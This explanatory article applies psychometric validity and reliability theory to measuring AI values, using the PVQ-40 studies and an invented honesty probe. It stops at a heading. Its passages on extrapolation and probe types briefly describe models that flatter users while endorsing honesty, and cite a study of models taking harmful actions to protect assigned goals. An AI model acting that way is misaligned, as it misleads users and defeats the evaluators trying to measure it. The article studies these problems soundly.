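# Measuring hard-to-define properties of AI systems: validity, reliability and the case of stated values

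## What it means to measure a property of an AI system

Developers and auditors often describe language models with words normally used for people, such as honest, cautious or impartial. Evaluators cannot observe a model's honesty directly, as they can its speed or price, so they have to infer it from the model's responses. Psychologists, who have the same problem with people, call such a property a construct. Over roughly a century they have developed psychometrics, a discipline for deciding when such inferences are sound. Researchers now apply its methods to AI systems, though some of those methods rely on assumptions about a person filling in a form that do not hold for a program that predicts text.

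In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models a questionnaire that psychologists had written for people. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, dated from 2024 and 2025 and came from American and Chinese companies. The questionnaire has forty short portraits of imaginary people, and the models rated how closely they resembled each one. The researchers used these ratings to calculate a profile for each model, with one score for each of ten values. The profiles were similar, with most models scoring high on self-direction, universalism and benevolence, and low on power, achievement and tradition.

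This profile accurately describes the models as independent-minded, kind and not much interested in power only if four conditions hold, and the profile alone can't establish any of them. The models must give much the same ratings if someone asks again next week or in slightly different words. The ratings must depend on the value in each portrait, not on a habit of picking high numbers or on memory of a published questionnaire. "Benevolence" must refer to something in a model that resembles what it refers to in a person. Finally, a model with a high benevolence score should act differently, somewhere outside the questionnaire, from a model with a low one.

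### Ten values and forty portraits

The ten values come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He derives the ten from three requirements of human existence: the needs of the body, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups.

| Group | Value | Goal |
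|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people, and nature |
| | Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| | Achievement | Personal success by social standards |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
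| | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |

The theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, because a person who seeks success can usually seek status by the same actions. Values on opposite sides conflict, because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Self-transcendence is therefore opposite self-enhancement, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Hedonism has elements of both openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. People differ widely in which values they put first, but the pattern of conflict and compatibility looks much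 the same across countries.

Researchers measure the values with several instruments, and studies of language models have often used the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ-40. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz (2013) explain in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that each portrait has two sentences, one about what matters to the person and one about what the person wants. A portrait for power, in paraphrase, describes a man who cares about being wealthy and would like to own costly things. The respondent chooses one of six answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and never has to rate "power" by name. The questionnaire takes this indirect approach because, as Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, people can recognise their own values by comparing themselves with someone else even if they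 have never put those values into abstract words.

The questionnaire has known weaknesses when used with people. Saris and colleagues object to the portrait just paraphrased because wealth is a possible source of power, not power itself, and a respondent might take it as a sign of achievement. When Schwartz compared his instruments, analyses of the PVQ-40 distinguished all ten values in only 44 per cent of 97 human samples.

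A language model has no body to keep alive, so an evaluator who scores it for "security" keeps Schwartz's label but drops part of the reasoning that gave the label its meaning. *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem by treating a construct in a model as a systematic pattern of responses, with no claim about a mental state behind it. This approach is defensible, but it means that the label refers to nothing if the responses do not form a steady pattern.

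### From items to a score

An item is one question, statement or scenario, such as a portrait in the PVQ-40. A score is the number that a fixed rule produces from the answers. For each value, Huang and colleagues averaged a model's ratings of the portraits for that value, then subtracted the model's average rating over all forty portraits. For example, a model that averaged 4.5 overall and 5.5 on the benevolence portraits would have a benevolence score of +1.0.

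The subtraction stops a model that rates everything generously from appearing to hold every value strongly. It also makes the scores relative. A score of +1.0 for benevolence means that the model rated it highly compared with its other values, but doesn't show how strong it is in absolute terms. Two models can have identical profiles even if one rated every portrait a full point higher.

Another defence against generous raters is the reverse-keyed item, on which agreement indicates less of the construct. A probe (any procedure that yields a score for a construct) might, for example, have twelve items on whether a model puts honesty above sparing people's feelings. One item might be "A friend should hear that his novel is weak before he sends it to publishers." A reverse-keyed item might be "It is better to praise a disappointing gift than to hurt the giver." The model rates its agreement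 from 1 to 6, and the evaluator subtracts the rating on each reverse-keyed item from 7. A model that answers 6 to everything scores 6 on the first item and 1 on the second. If half the items are reverse-keyed, its average score is 3.5, the middle of the scale, which is the right score for a respondent with no detectable preference.

The PVQ-40 lacks this protection. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a version in which every portrait describes someone who holds the value in question, so an inclination to agree raises the raw scores for all ten values together. Subtracting the average score removes only the part of that inclination that is the same for every portrait.

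To compare two sets of scores, researchers mostly use the Pearson correlation, written r, which runs from –1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the two sets rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 means no linear relation, and –1 means that one falls as the other rises. When Huang and colleagues correlated each model's ten scores with those of every other model, r exceeded 0.85 for all pairs that did not involve Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average correlation with the rest was 0.70. Like the centred profile, correlation ignores level, so r is still 1 if one set of scores is exactly two points above the other throughout.

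### How a language model answers an item

A person reads a portrait, thinks, and ticks a box. A language model receives a text prompt containing the instructions and the item, and calculates a probability for every token (word or piece of a word) that might come next. The answer is a token selected using those probabilities. For a six-point item, for example, the model might assign 55 per cent to "5", 25 per cent to "4", 15 per cent to "6" and 5 per cent to "3".

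The evaluator chooses how the software selects the token. If the software draws at random according to the probabilities, repeated runs give different answers, which average 4.8 in this example. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "5" rises from 55 to about 78 per cent. At temperature 0, the software takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and the model answers "5" every time.

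Both PVQ-40 studies used temperature 0 or the lowest setting available. Zhang and colleagues did so to reduce random noise, which it does, but it also hides how probable the recorded answer was, which an evaluator would want to know. A model that gives "5" a probability of 55 per cent and a model that gives it 99 per cent produce identical records, although in the first model "5" is only slightly more probable than all the other answers combined.

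The wording of the prompt also matters, and can even change the question. Zhang and colleagues told each model to compare the portrait with its own operating principles and alignment directives, and not to reply that an AI has no feelings. These instructions are understandable, since models may otherwise decline to answer. But a person who takes the PVQ-40 reports a resemblance to another person, whereas a model under these instructions reports whether a portrait fits the rules it was trained to follow, which could be a different property. Zhang and colleagues also requested the number first and a short explanation after it. Because a model produces its tokens in order, the explanation cannot have shaped the number, unless the model had already reasoned in text before its visible answer.

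A model's answers can also depend on whether the items share a conversation. Zhang and colleagues put each portrait in a separate prompt, so that no answer could affect the next. If an evaluator instead presents all forty in one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text from which it predicts the later ones. After answering "very much like me" to one portrait of a kind person, it may repeat that answer for the next because the first is in the text. People also try to be consistent, but with a model the evaluator can remove this effect by starting a new conversation for each item. It is therefore important for a study to report which method it used.

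### True score, error and reliability

All these influences mean that a single score mixes something stable with something accidental. The classical model of measurement puts this in one line:

X = T + E

X is the observed score. T is the true score, defined as the average the respondent would obtain over endlessly many independent repetitions of the measurement. E is the error, the amount by which this particular result departs from that average. By construction the errors average out to zero, and across respondents they are uncorrelated with the true scores, so the variances (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) simply add up:

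Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Reliability runs from 0, where all differences between respondents' scores are due to error, to 1, where none are. Suppose that on the invented honesty probe, the observed scores of a varied group of models have a variance of 0.40, of which 0.30 is true variance and 0.10 is error. The reliability is then 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. Evaluators can't observe the true score T directly, so they estimate this ratio from repeated or parallel measurements.

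Reliability depends on which people or models take the test. If we give the same probe, with the same error variance of 0.10, to a group of models so similar that their true scores have a variance of only 0.05, reliability falls to 0.05 / 0.15, or about 0.33. The drop comes entirely from the smaller differences between the models. This matters in practice because the models tested by Huang and colleagues had closely similar profiles, while their 47 human participants varied widely. A questionnaire's reliability in people therefore does not establish its reliability in models.

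The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a repetition. If an evaluator repeats one fixed prompt at temperature 0, the answers hardly change, so error looks negligible and reliability looks nearly perfect. Any effect of that particular wording is then counted in T and mistaken for a stable trait, because the evaluator has no other wording to compare it with. Huang and colleagues used five wordings of the questionnaire and ran each ten times with the portraits in a new order. Scores varied across the wordings by an average of 9.3 per cent of their mean, compared with 2.5 per cent for a separate task in which the models chose between courses of action.

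### Reliable and still wrong

A bathroom scale that shows 74.0 kilograms every morning for someone who weighs 70 is highly reliable. In classical test theory, 74 is even the person's "true score", because that term means the average of endless repeated weighings. The word "true" misleads many readers here. Repeating a measurement can reveal random error, but not an error that is the same every time.

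If the scale is repaired and correctly shows 70 kilograms, its owner would still be wrong to read that number as a measure of fitness, because a rower and a person who never exercises can both weigh that much. Psychologists would say that this interpretation lacks construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the named construct. There are rival definitions, some of which require that the construct cause the score. Low reliability does rule out validity. If the reading jumped by twenty kilograms between one weighing and the next, it would be useless as a measure of either weight or fitness.

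The values profile could fail in the same way as the second scale. After a model's initial training, developers train it further to give answers that people approve of, and the model might rate the benevolent portraits highly for that reason alone. It would do so on every run and under every wording, so the profile would be highly reliable. The score would be a good measure of which answers the model has learned to give about itself, but it might be a poor measure of what the model prioritizes when two users' interests conflict.

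### What benchmark builders do in practice

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often people who build tests for language models deal with these issues. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search for language model benchmarks left 2,189 papers, which GPT-4o mini screened down to 522. On a sample of 50 papers that people had also sorted, the model had a precision of 80 per cent and a recall of 89 per cent. Then 29 experts went through the 522 papers by hand and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a codebook on the phenomenon (their word for the construct), the task, the scoring and the claims, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories.

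Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions concerned something the field has no agreed definition for. Some justification for treating the benchmark as a valid measure appeared in 53.4 per cent of papers. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84 per cent cannot tell from the reported comparisons whether a gap between two models exceeds the error in their scores. Datasets that were easy to obtain supplied all of the material in 12.3 per cent of papers and part of it in another 27.0 per cent.

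The review has a reliability problem of its own, which Bean and colleagues report. Two reviewers independently coded a random subset of 46 papers. They agreed on whether a paper defined its phenomenon only 53.7 per cent of the time, for a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with 0 meaning chance level) of 0.07. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 78 per cent of the time would agree on about 66 per cent of papers. Although the subset is small, agreement this low means the figure of 78.2 per cent deserves little weight. Agreement on whether a paper addressed validity was also weak, with a kappa of 0.31. The review omits benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

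Bean and colleagues say that benchmarks built on established psychometric categories measure concepts with clear and widely accepted meanings, and they cite "harmlessness" as a contested concept. This only partly helps with a values questionnaire for chatbots. Psychologists agree that benevolence in people means care for those with whom one is in frequent personal contact. A chatbot that starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones has no such contacts, so someone has to decide what benevolence means for it before any item can measure it.

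## Defining the value and the claim the score must support

People disagree about what counts as dishonest, even though honesty seems easier than benevolence to apply to a chatbot, whose statements people can check. Some count only false statements, while others also count a silence that leaves somebody with a wrong belief. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, illustrate the problem with the example of aggressiveness. If one psychologist uses the word for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it does not. Whoever proposes a test therefore has to explain the theory behind it clearly enough for others to accept or reject it.

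### The honesty probe

The invented probe of whether a model puts honesty above sparing people's feelings needs a definition of its construct before anyone writes its items. Honesty here means giving people accurate information that matters to them, including information they have not asked for. The construct is the priority a model gives to honesty when the information is likely to hurt. It excludes ignorance, because a model that repeats a wrong date from its training data is mistaken rather than dishonest. It also excludes tone, because a model can gently tell a novelist that the plot doesn't make sense. The construct concerns only which one the model puts first when honesty and sparing feelings conflict, so a model could rate both honesty and kindness very highly in general and still score anywhere on the scale.

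The probe has twelve statements about six kinds of situation: creative work, gifts, appearance, performance at work, friendship and bad news. Each situation has one statement on which agreement favours honesty and one reverse-keyed statement. The evaluator puts every statement in a new conversation, reverses the ratings on the reverse-keyed ones and averages all twelve. A score near 6 indicates a strong preference for honesty and a score near 1 a strong preference for sparing feelings. Suppose that one model scores 4.8. (This and all later numbers for the probe are illustrative.)

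### What "the model values honesty" can mean

An evaluator might write that the model values honesty, based on that score of 4.8. Readers could interpret this statement in at least five ways.

| Meaning | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| The model endorses honesty when asked | Answers that stay much the same across runs and wordings, and that do not come from a habit of agreeing |
| The model chooses the honest option in a written dilemma | Choices across many different scenarios, with the order and labels of the options varied |
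| The model is honest in an actual task when honesty conflicts with kindness | Transcripts of realistic tasks in which the truth is unwelcome, coded by people who do not know the model's score |
| The model represents honesty as a goal | An internal state that tracks honesty, and experiments in which changing that state changes the model's replies |
| The developer specified honesty | The developer's published specification or training instructions |

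A model's stated values are those it endorses when asked, while its choices and actions in concrete situations are evidence of its revealed values. A written dilemma is weaker evidence than an actual task because it involves no real user hoping for praise.

Claims about internal goals need a different kind of study. Researchers can train a classifier, called an activation probe, on the numbers a model computes while it processes text. If the probe separates honest replies from flattering ones with high accuracy, the model contains information about the difference, but that information may not affect its replies. To show that honesty works as a goal, researchers would have to alter the internal state and see the replies change in the predicted direction.

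The developer's specification is the easiest of the five to check and requires no responses from the model. But it records what the developer intended, which training may not have achieved.

A careless prompt can confuse these meanings. For example, Zhang and colleagues' instruction about operating principles mixes what the developer specified with what the model tends to do. The honesty probe avoids that instruction, but it still measures only agreement with general statements. Its score is direct evidence of a stated value, but any claim about how the model will treat a user who has written a bad novel requires a further inference.

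### What the respondent is

A language model's answers to a questionnaire, unlike a person's, could be attributed to any of three things. The first is the weights, the numbers that training fixes and every copy of the model shares. The second is the assistant persona, the character that the developer trains the model to adopt when a user opens a chat. The third is the model together with its system prompt, the text a company places before each conversation to set the model's role and rules.

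Every reply from a model depends on both its weights and a prompt, so an evaluator who leaves out the system prompt is testing one more condition, usually the default persona, rather than a bare model. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language model research in psychology, gives an example from a study by a different Huang and colleagues (2024). The personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed stable for about four months, across two versions of the model, but shifted when prompts assigned it a character or a personality profile. The scores were therefore stable for the model under its usual prompt, and it would be a mistake to attribute that personality to the weights alone.

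The choice of respondent also changes the reliability of the score. In the earlier illustration, observed scores had a variance of 0.40, of which 0.30 was true variance. Suppose that these scores came from several models, each tested under several system prompts, and that 0.12 of the true variance reflects differences between models and 0.18 differences between prompts within a model. If the respondent is a model with its prompt, reliability stays at 0.75, which supports fairly dependable statements about particular deployments. If the respondent is the model regardless of prompt, the 0.18 becomes error, and a score from one randomly chosen prompt has a reliability of only 0.12/0.40, or 0.30, which is too low for a dependable statement about the model.

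Lin warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants. The completions share one set of weights and one training history, so treating them as independent makes confidence intervals far too narrow. Lin argues that a model fits neither of the usual statistical roles, a single participant or a population of varied individuals, and that researchers have to justify their assumptions instead of borrowing them from human studies.

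Companies also update models without changing the name that users see, so a score needs a version and a date. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose profiles of AI systems that each cover one version and a limited domain. The respondent for the honesty probe will be a named version of a model under the system prompt of one service that gives writers feedback on their manuscripts.

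### A place in a network of laws

Once an evaluator has settled on the construct and the respondent, they still need to know what would make the score a valid measure. Psychologists have given three main answers.

Cronbach and Meehl developed their account of construct validation after serving on an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what research should support a test before it is published. Some tests need no theory of a hidden trait. An employer may not care whether applicants can arrange blocks, as long as the test predicts something the employer does care about. Other tests directly sample the skill they measure. Construct validation is for qualities that no outcome or set of tasks fully defines, such as the priority of honesty over feelings.

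Cronbach and Meehl hold that making clear what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They call a system of such laws a nomological network. The laws can connect observable things with one another, constructs with observable things, or constructs with other constructs, and they can be statistical. A construct is scientifically admissible only if at least some laws in its network involve observable things.

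Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety requires interpretation, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. They then add further results: a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or vocational aims. Of the two interpretations, only proneness to anxiety fits all of these results.

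A network for the honesty probe might predict that models with higher scores more often point out the main fault in a weak manuscript and less often give in when a user insists on a false opinion. It might also predict that scores are unrelated to knowledge of grammar. If one of these predictions fails, the evaluator cannot tell from the data whether the probe is bad or the theory is wrong. Cronbach and Meehl accept this, because in their view researchers adopt a construct for as long as its predictions hold and never prove it correct.

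### An argument from score to use

In 1989, Samuel Messick redefined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores, rather than a property of the test. By this definition, the honesty probe itself is neither valid nor invalid. The claim that a score of 4.8 reflects a stable stated preference might have good support, but the claim that the model will give honest feedback has none.

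Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure, which he sets out in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013). The evaluator first writes out the proposed interpretation and use as an argument, stating every inference and assumption, and then judges whether the argument is coherent, complete and plausible. Kane describes four inferences that commonly link responses to a use: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The approach appeals to evaluators because they have fewer inferences to defend when they make a modest claim than when they make an ambitious one.

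*Whose consensus is it anyway?* identifies a drawback of the official definition of "validity", which is that the word now has two meanings. Many people, including many specialists, still use it for the factual question of whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Officially, it refers to an evaluation of whether an interpretation is justifiable, even if that interpretation doesn't involve measurement. A reader who sees the word in a company's report may assume the first meaning when the company has only argued for the second.

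### An attribute that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) wanted to make validity a factual question again. In *The Concept of Validity*, they set two conditions for a valid test: the attribute exists, and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the reasoning. Nobody can measure something that does not exist, and if the attribute exists but does not affect the scores, the test measures something else or nothing.

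The dissertation separates validity, a property that a test has or lacks, from validation, the activity of finding out whether the test has it. Truth and inquiry are related in a similar way, since people can disagree about the evidence for a statement while agreeing on what it would mean for the statement to be true. On this account validity does not come in degrees, whereas Cronbach and Meehl thought the task was to state the degree of validity as definitely as possible. The account also rejects the usual rule that a test with poor reliability cannot be valid. The bathroom scale with the jumping readings would still be a valid measure of weight, though a very bad one, if weight helps cause the readings.

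For the honesty probe, the two conditions are that models differ in the priority they give to honesty and that these differences cause their scores to differ. If the scores differ only because some developers trained their models harder to win approval, the probe is invalid, no matter what its scores correlate with.

### Which account suits language models

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the three and recommends Cronbach and Meehl's. He focuses mainly on capabilities such as reasoning, but counts morality among the complex properties that researchers now test for.

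Freiesleben objects to the causal account because it requires researchers to show that a model possesses reasoning as an internal attribute, when all they have observed is behaviour that resembles human reasoning. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or facts about a particular place. Freiesleben thinks it would go too far to stop claiming to measure capabilities, as a strict defender of the causal account could propose, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. He also considers a looser version of the account, in which a capability is a pattern of behaviour. But one behaviour generally does not cause another, so this version describes correlations, as a network does.

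Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a claim about a construct but offer little help in working out what the construct is. Kane accepts that theoretical constructs typically need a network. Freiesleben adds that a network is easier to build for models than for people. Psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests, which is one reason their networks are thin, but a researcher can easily run one model through many benchmarks. He would start from established theories of human ability, partly because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, and revise the theories where models turn out to differ.

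A defender of the causal account has good answers. Researchers can't yet find reasoning inside a model, which makes a test hard to validate, but the test could still be valid under Borsboom's definition. The definition also requires less than Freiesleben suggests. Borsboom allows that differences in an attribute can cause differences in scores between individuals even if the attribute is not a causal agent inside each one. A defender could therefore show that differences in models' priorities cause differences in their scores, without having to locate an honesty circuit in every model.

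The strongest causal objection is that correlations are "not enough, no matter what their size", as Borsboom and colleagues put it. Freiesleben replies that any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. This reply is fair for capabilities but less reassuring for values. A model that has learned only which answers sound good can't use that to solve a new equation, but it can use it to consistently endorse honesty and fairness and reject flattery. If some models have had more of this training than others, their scores on all three will rise and fall together, as a network of questionnaires would predict. A network for values therefore has to include behaviour that loses the model some approval, such as telling a hopeful writer that a book is not ready.

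The best answer on Kane's side is that many useful claims don't involve a theoretical construct. An evaluator may want to say only that a model named the main fault in 83 of 100 weak manuscripts and would do about as well on similar ones. This claim is about observable performance, so it depends more on a fair sample of manuscripts than on a theory of honesty. A network also doesn't establish whether anyone should act on a score. Freiesleben concedes that his preferred account would benefit from the inferential tradition when people consider the legal or ethical implications of scores. Those implications already matter to anyone who wants a value score in order to choose a model.

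Freiesleben seems right that an evaluator should relate honesty to other concepts before writing test items, because otherwise the evaluator has no way to notice that the items measure something else. But the network of relations alone is too easy to satisfy. For a claim about values, the evaluator should also state the inferences from the score to the claim, as Kane proposes, and ask at each one whether something other than the value could have produced the result.

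### More evidence for stronger claims

The amount of evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), Lin sorts studies by the role the model plays. If researchers use a model as a tool, for example to classify customer reviews by mood, they mainly have to show that it does so accurately. If the model itself is being evaluated, they need evidence that scores hold up across runs and wordings, that the items belong together, that the responses arise in the way the interpretation assumes, and that the scores relate as expected to other measures. A model that stands in for human respondents must also match data from a defined human population, including the spread of answers and the relations between them. Claims that a model works as human cognition does need the most evidence and require experiments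 on the model's internal mechanisms.

Lin calls it a category error to support a claim about the model with evidence that only suits a claim about a tool. An evaluator would make this error by concluding that a model values honesty because it can sort statements into honest and dishonest with 95 per cent accuracy, since a skilled liar could do the same.

The scheme is a useful check, but it does not fit values perfectly. Lin's table of requirements marks experiments on internal mechanisms as not applicable when the model is the target of evaluation, and requires them only for theories of human cognition. But the claim that a model represents honesty as a goal needs such experiments, even though it concerns only the model. The requirements also don't increase quite as steadily as a ladder implies, since evidence about how responses arise is compulsory for an evaluation target but only recommended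 for a simulated human respondent. The principle that evidence should grow with the claim still holds, but evaluators should apply it to the exact sentence they intend to write, not only to the category of study.

Lin recommends starting with a label that describes the behaviour itself, such as "response-organization tendency" instead of "conscientiousness". A label that draws an analogy with the human trait requires an explicit argument for the analogy. Evaluators should use the plain human word only when they have evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the instrument measures the same construct in the same way in people and in models. Under this rule, a report on the invented probe should describe the result as agreement with statements that favour honesty. The rule applies even when the evaluator compares only models with one another, because readers will still give "honest"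 its human meaning.

### The honesty claim, link by link

Suppose the company behind the manuscript service wants a model that will tell writers the truth about weak work, and accepts any model that scores at least 4.5 on the probe. The model that scored 4.8 passes. In accepting it, the company takes Kane's four inferences for granted.

Scoring converts the model's replies into the number 4.8. This assumes that each rating expresses agreement with the statement and that the scoring rule treats every reply sensibly. When the model refuses to rate some statements, the score can depend on how the rule handles refusals. If the model declined to rate three of the twelve statements and averaged 4.8 on the other nine, dropping the refusals gives 4.8, but counting each as 3.5, the middle of the scale, gives about 4.48, and the model fails. Neither rule is obviously correct, so the evaluator should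 choose one before seeing any results.

The next step is to treat 4.8 as the average score the model would get across other statements of the same kind, other wordings and other runs. This generalisation assumes that the twelve statements are a fair sample and that their exact wording matters little. It would fail if a reworded set gave the same model 3.9. It would also fail if the company's system prompt told the model to be encouraging and the evaluator had tested the model without that prompt, because the score would then not describe the model as the company uses it.

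Extrapolation is the inference from the model's questionnaire answers to its behaviour in the service. It assumes that whatever leads the model to agree that a friend should hear the truth about his novel also leads it to tell a user the truth about hers. Training for approval could easily produce a model that endorses candour but praises weak manuscripts, because both can win approval. Refining the twelve statements cannot rule this out, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside the probe, such as the model's feedback on manuscripts with known faults.

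The company's decision also assumes that writers are better off with a model that scores above 4.5 than with one that scores below it. This could be false even if the first three inferences are sound. Models that pass might still flatter a third of the writers, or the service might attract anxious beginners who give up after blunt criticism. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that justifying what a score means and justifying how people use it are different concerns that need different methods. Where to put the cut-off depends on how the company weighs false encouragement against discouragement, which further study of the model's honesty cannot settle.

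The company has to defend all four steps in the chain, but an evaluator can make a narrower claim that requires only scoring and generalisation to hold. For example, the evaluator could report that this version of the model, under this system prompt, tends to agree with statements that favour honesty.

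## Choosing a probe

Evaluators who want to claim more than a questionnaire supports can make the model choose between values, give it a concrete dilemma, categorize its open-ended answers, or examine its internal activations. Each method provides evidence that ratings don't, but requires its own assumptions.

### Rating-scale questionnaires

Evaluators can take items from an inventory such as the PVQ-40, write new ones, or have a language model write them. The score is the average rating, as in the honesty probe. Evaluators who can see the model's token probabilities can weight each possible rating by its probability instead of sampling answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared the two methods in seven models. Scores from 30 runs at temperature 1 correlated at 0.999 with the probability-weighted scores, so the choice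 between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

Questionnaires are quick to run, since forty short answers produce a full PVQ-40 profile. Researchers who use them assume that a model's ratings of general statements reflect its priorities. This assumption often fails because the wording makes it obvious which value is being tested, and endorsing that value involves no trade-off. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes evidence that models rate the items for one value consistently, but that this consistency weakens when researchers measure how likely the models are to produce particular replies to everyday questions. It suggests that obvious wording lets models recognise the value and give the approved answer.

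### Forced choices

A forced-choice item requires the model to favor some options over others. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) lists three common formats: the respondent picks one option, ranks them all, or chooses the most and least fitting. An item for the honesty probe might ask whether accuracy or the writer's confidence matters more in feedback on a first novel.

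Forced-choice questions assume that the model chooses an option for the value it represents. Evaluators therefore try to make the options sound equally respectable, because the model may otherwise pick the nicer one. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a test that compares 16 values in every possible pair and in both orders, which takes 240 questions. Forced choices typically fail when a model has no real preference and picks the first option, or the one labelled "A". A neutral option would help, but it lets the model avoid hard choices.

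### From choices to a ranking

Researchers often turn such choices into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. It gives each value a positive strength, w, and sets the probability that the language model chooses value i over value j at:

P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Suppose a model chooses between honesty, kindness and privacy, with 30 questions for each pair. Software estimates the strength of each value by finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. In this example, strengths of 4 for honesty, 2 for kindness and 1 for privacy fit the choices exactly.

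| Pair | Observed choices | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty over kindness | 20 of 30 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| Kindness over privacy | 20 of 30 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| Honesty over privacy | 24 of 30 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of each strength, s, which turns the formula into:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^–(sᵢ – sⱼ))

The logarithms here are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Subtracting their average gives scores of +0.69 for honesty, 0 for kindness and –0.69 for privacy.

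Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to all three scores changes nothing. A model that cared strongly about all three values and a model that barely cared about any of them could make the same 90 choices and get the same scores, so forced choices reveal relative priorities and not absolute strength. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses the method to build one scale for how much a model minds losing each goal and another for how much it minds committing each harm. Each scale has its own arbitrary zero, so a goal and a harm with equal scores need not matter equally to the model.

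Counting wins has the same limitation. Honesty wins 44 times, kindness 30 and privacy 16, for a total of 90, and that total is the same for every model that takes the test. A model that chooses privacy more often than another must therefore choose honesty or kindness less often. When the three counts have the same variance across models, the average correlation between them is exactly –0.5, whatever the models value. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) warns that these counts don't support valid comparisons between respondents. It instead uses item response models, which estimate a respondent's level on each trait from the pattern of choices.

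The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one ordering explains all the choices. If the language model had chosen privacy over honesty in 18 of the 30 questions, with the other results unchanged, honesty would beat kindness, kindness would beat privacy, and privacy would beat honesty. The software would still put honesty narrowly first and predict that it beats privacy about 54 per cent of the time, although the observed share would be 40 per cent. Evaluators should therefore compare predicted and observed shares before publishing a ranking.

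### Concrete dilemmas

A dilemma describes a situation and offers actions that an evaluator has matched to values. *RobotValues* (2026) uses dilemmas with images to test models that might control household robots. When a model selects an action, the value matched to it gets a win over the values matched to the rejected actions, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the wins into scores. In other tests, such as the LitmusValues dilemmas, one action can count as a win for several values.

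These scores assume that the model chose the action because of the value matched to it. A model might tell a novelist about a plot hole because the deadline is tomorrow, and the evaluator would still attribute the choice to honesty. The stakes can also decide the answer, since almost any model will look honest if the truth saves a life and causes only mild embarrassment in every dilemma. Evaluators need many scenarios per pair of values to average out such details, so dilemmas take more work than ratings.

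Changing the items seems to affect results more than changing the answer format does. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, first choosing one of three ways to handle emotions and then rating all three. Every significant correlation between personality and strategy had the same direction in both formats. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared direct statements with scenarios about the same traits, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of –0.067 across models. The evidence on answer format comes from a single model playing assigned characters, and *GYROval* reports conflicting findings elsewhere. But a correlation near zero means evaluators can't treat a questionnaire and a set of scenarios as interchangeable.

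### Coded free text

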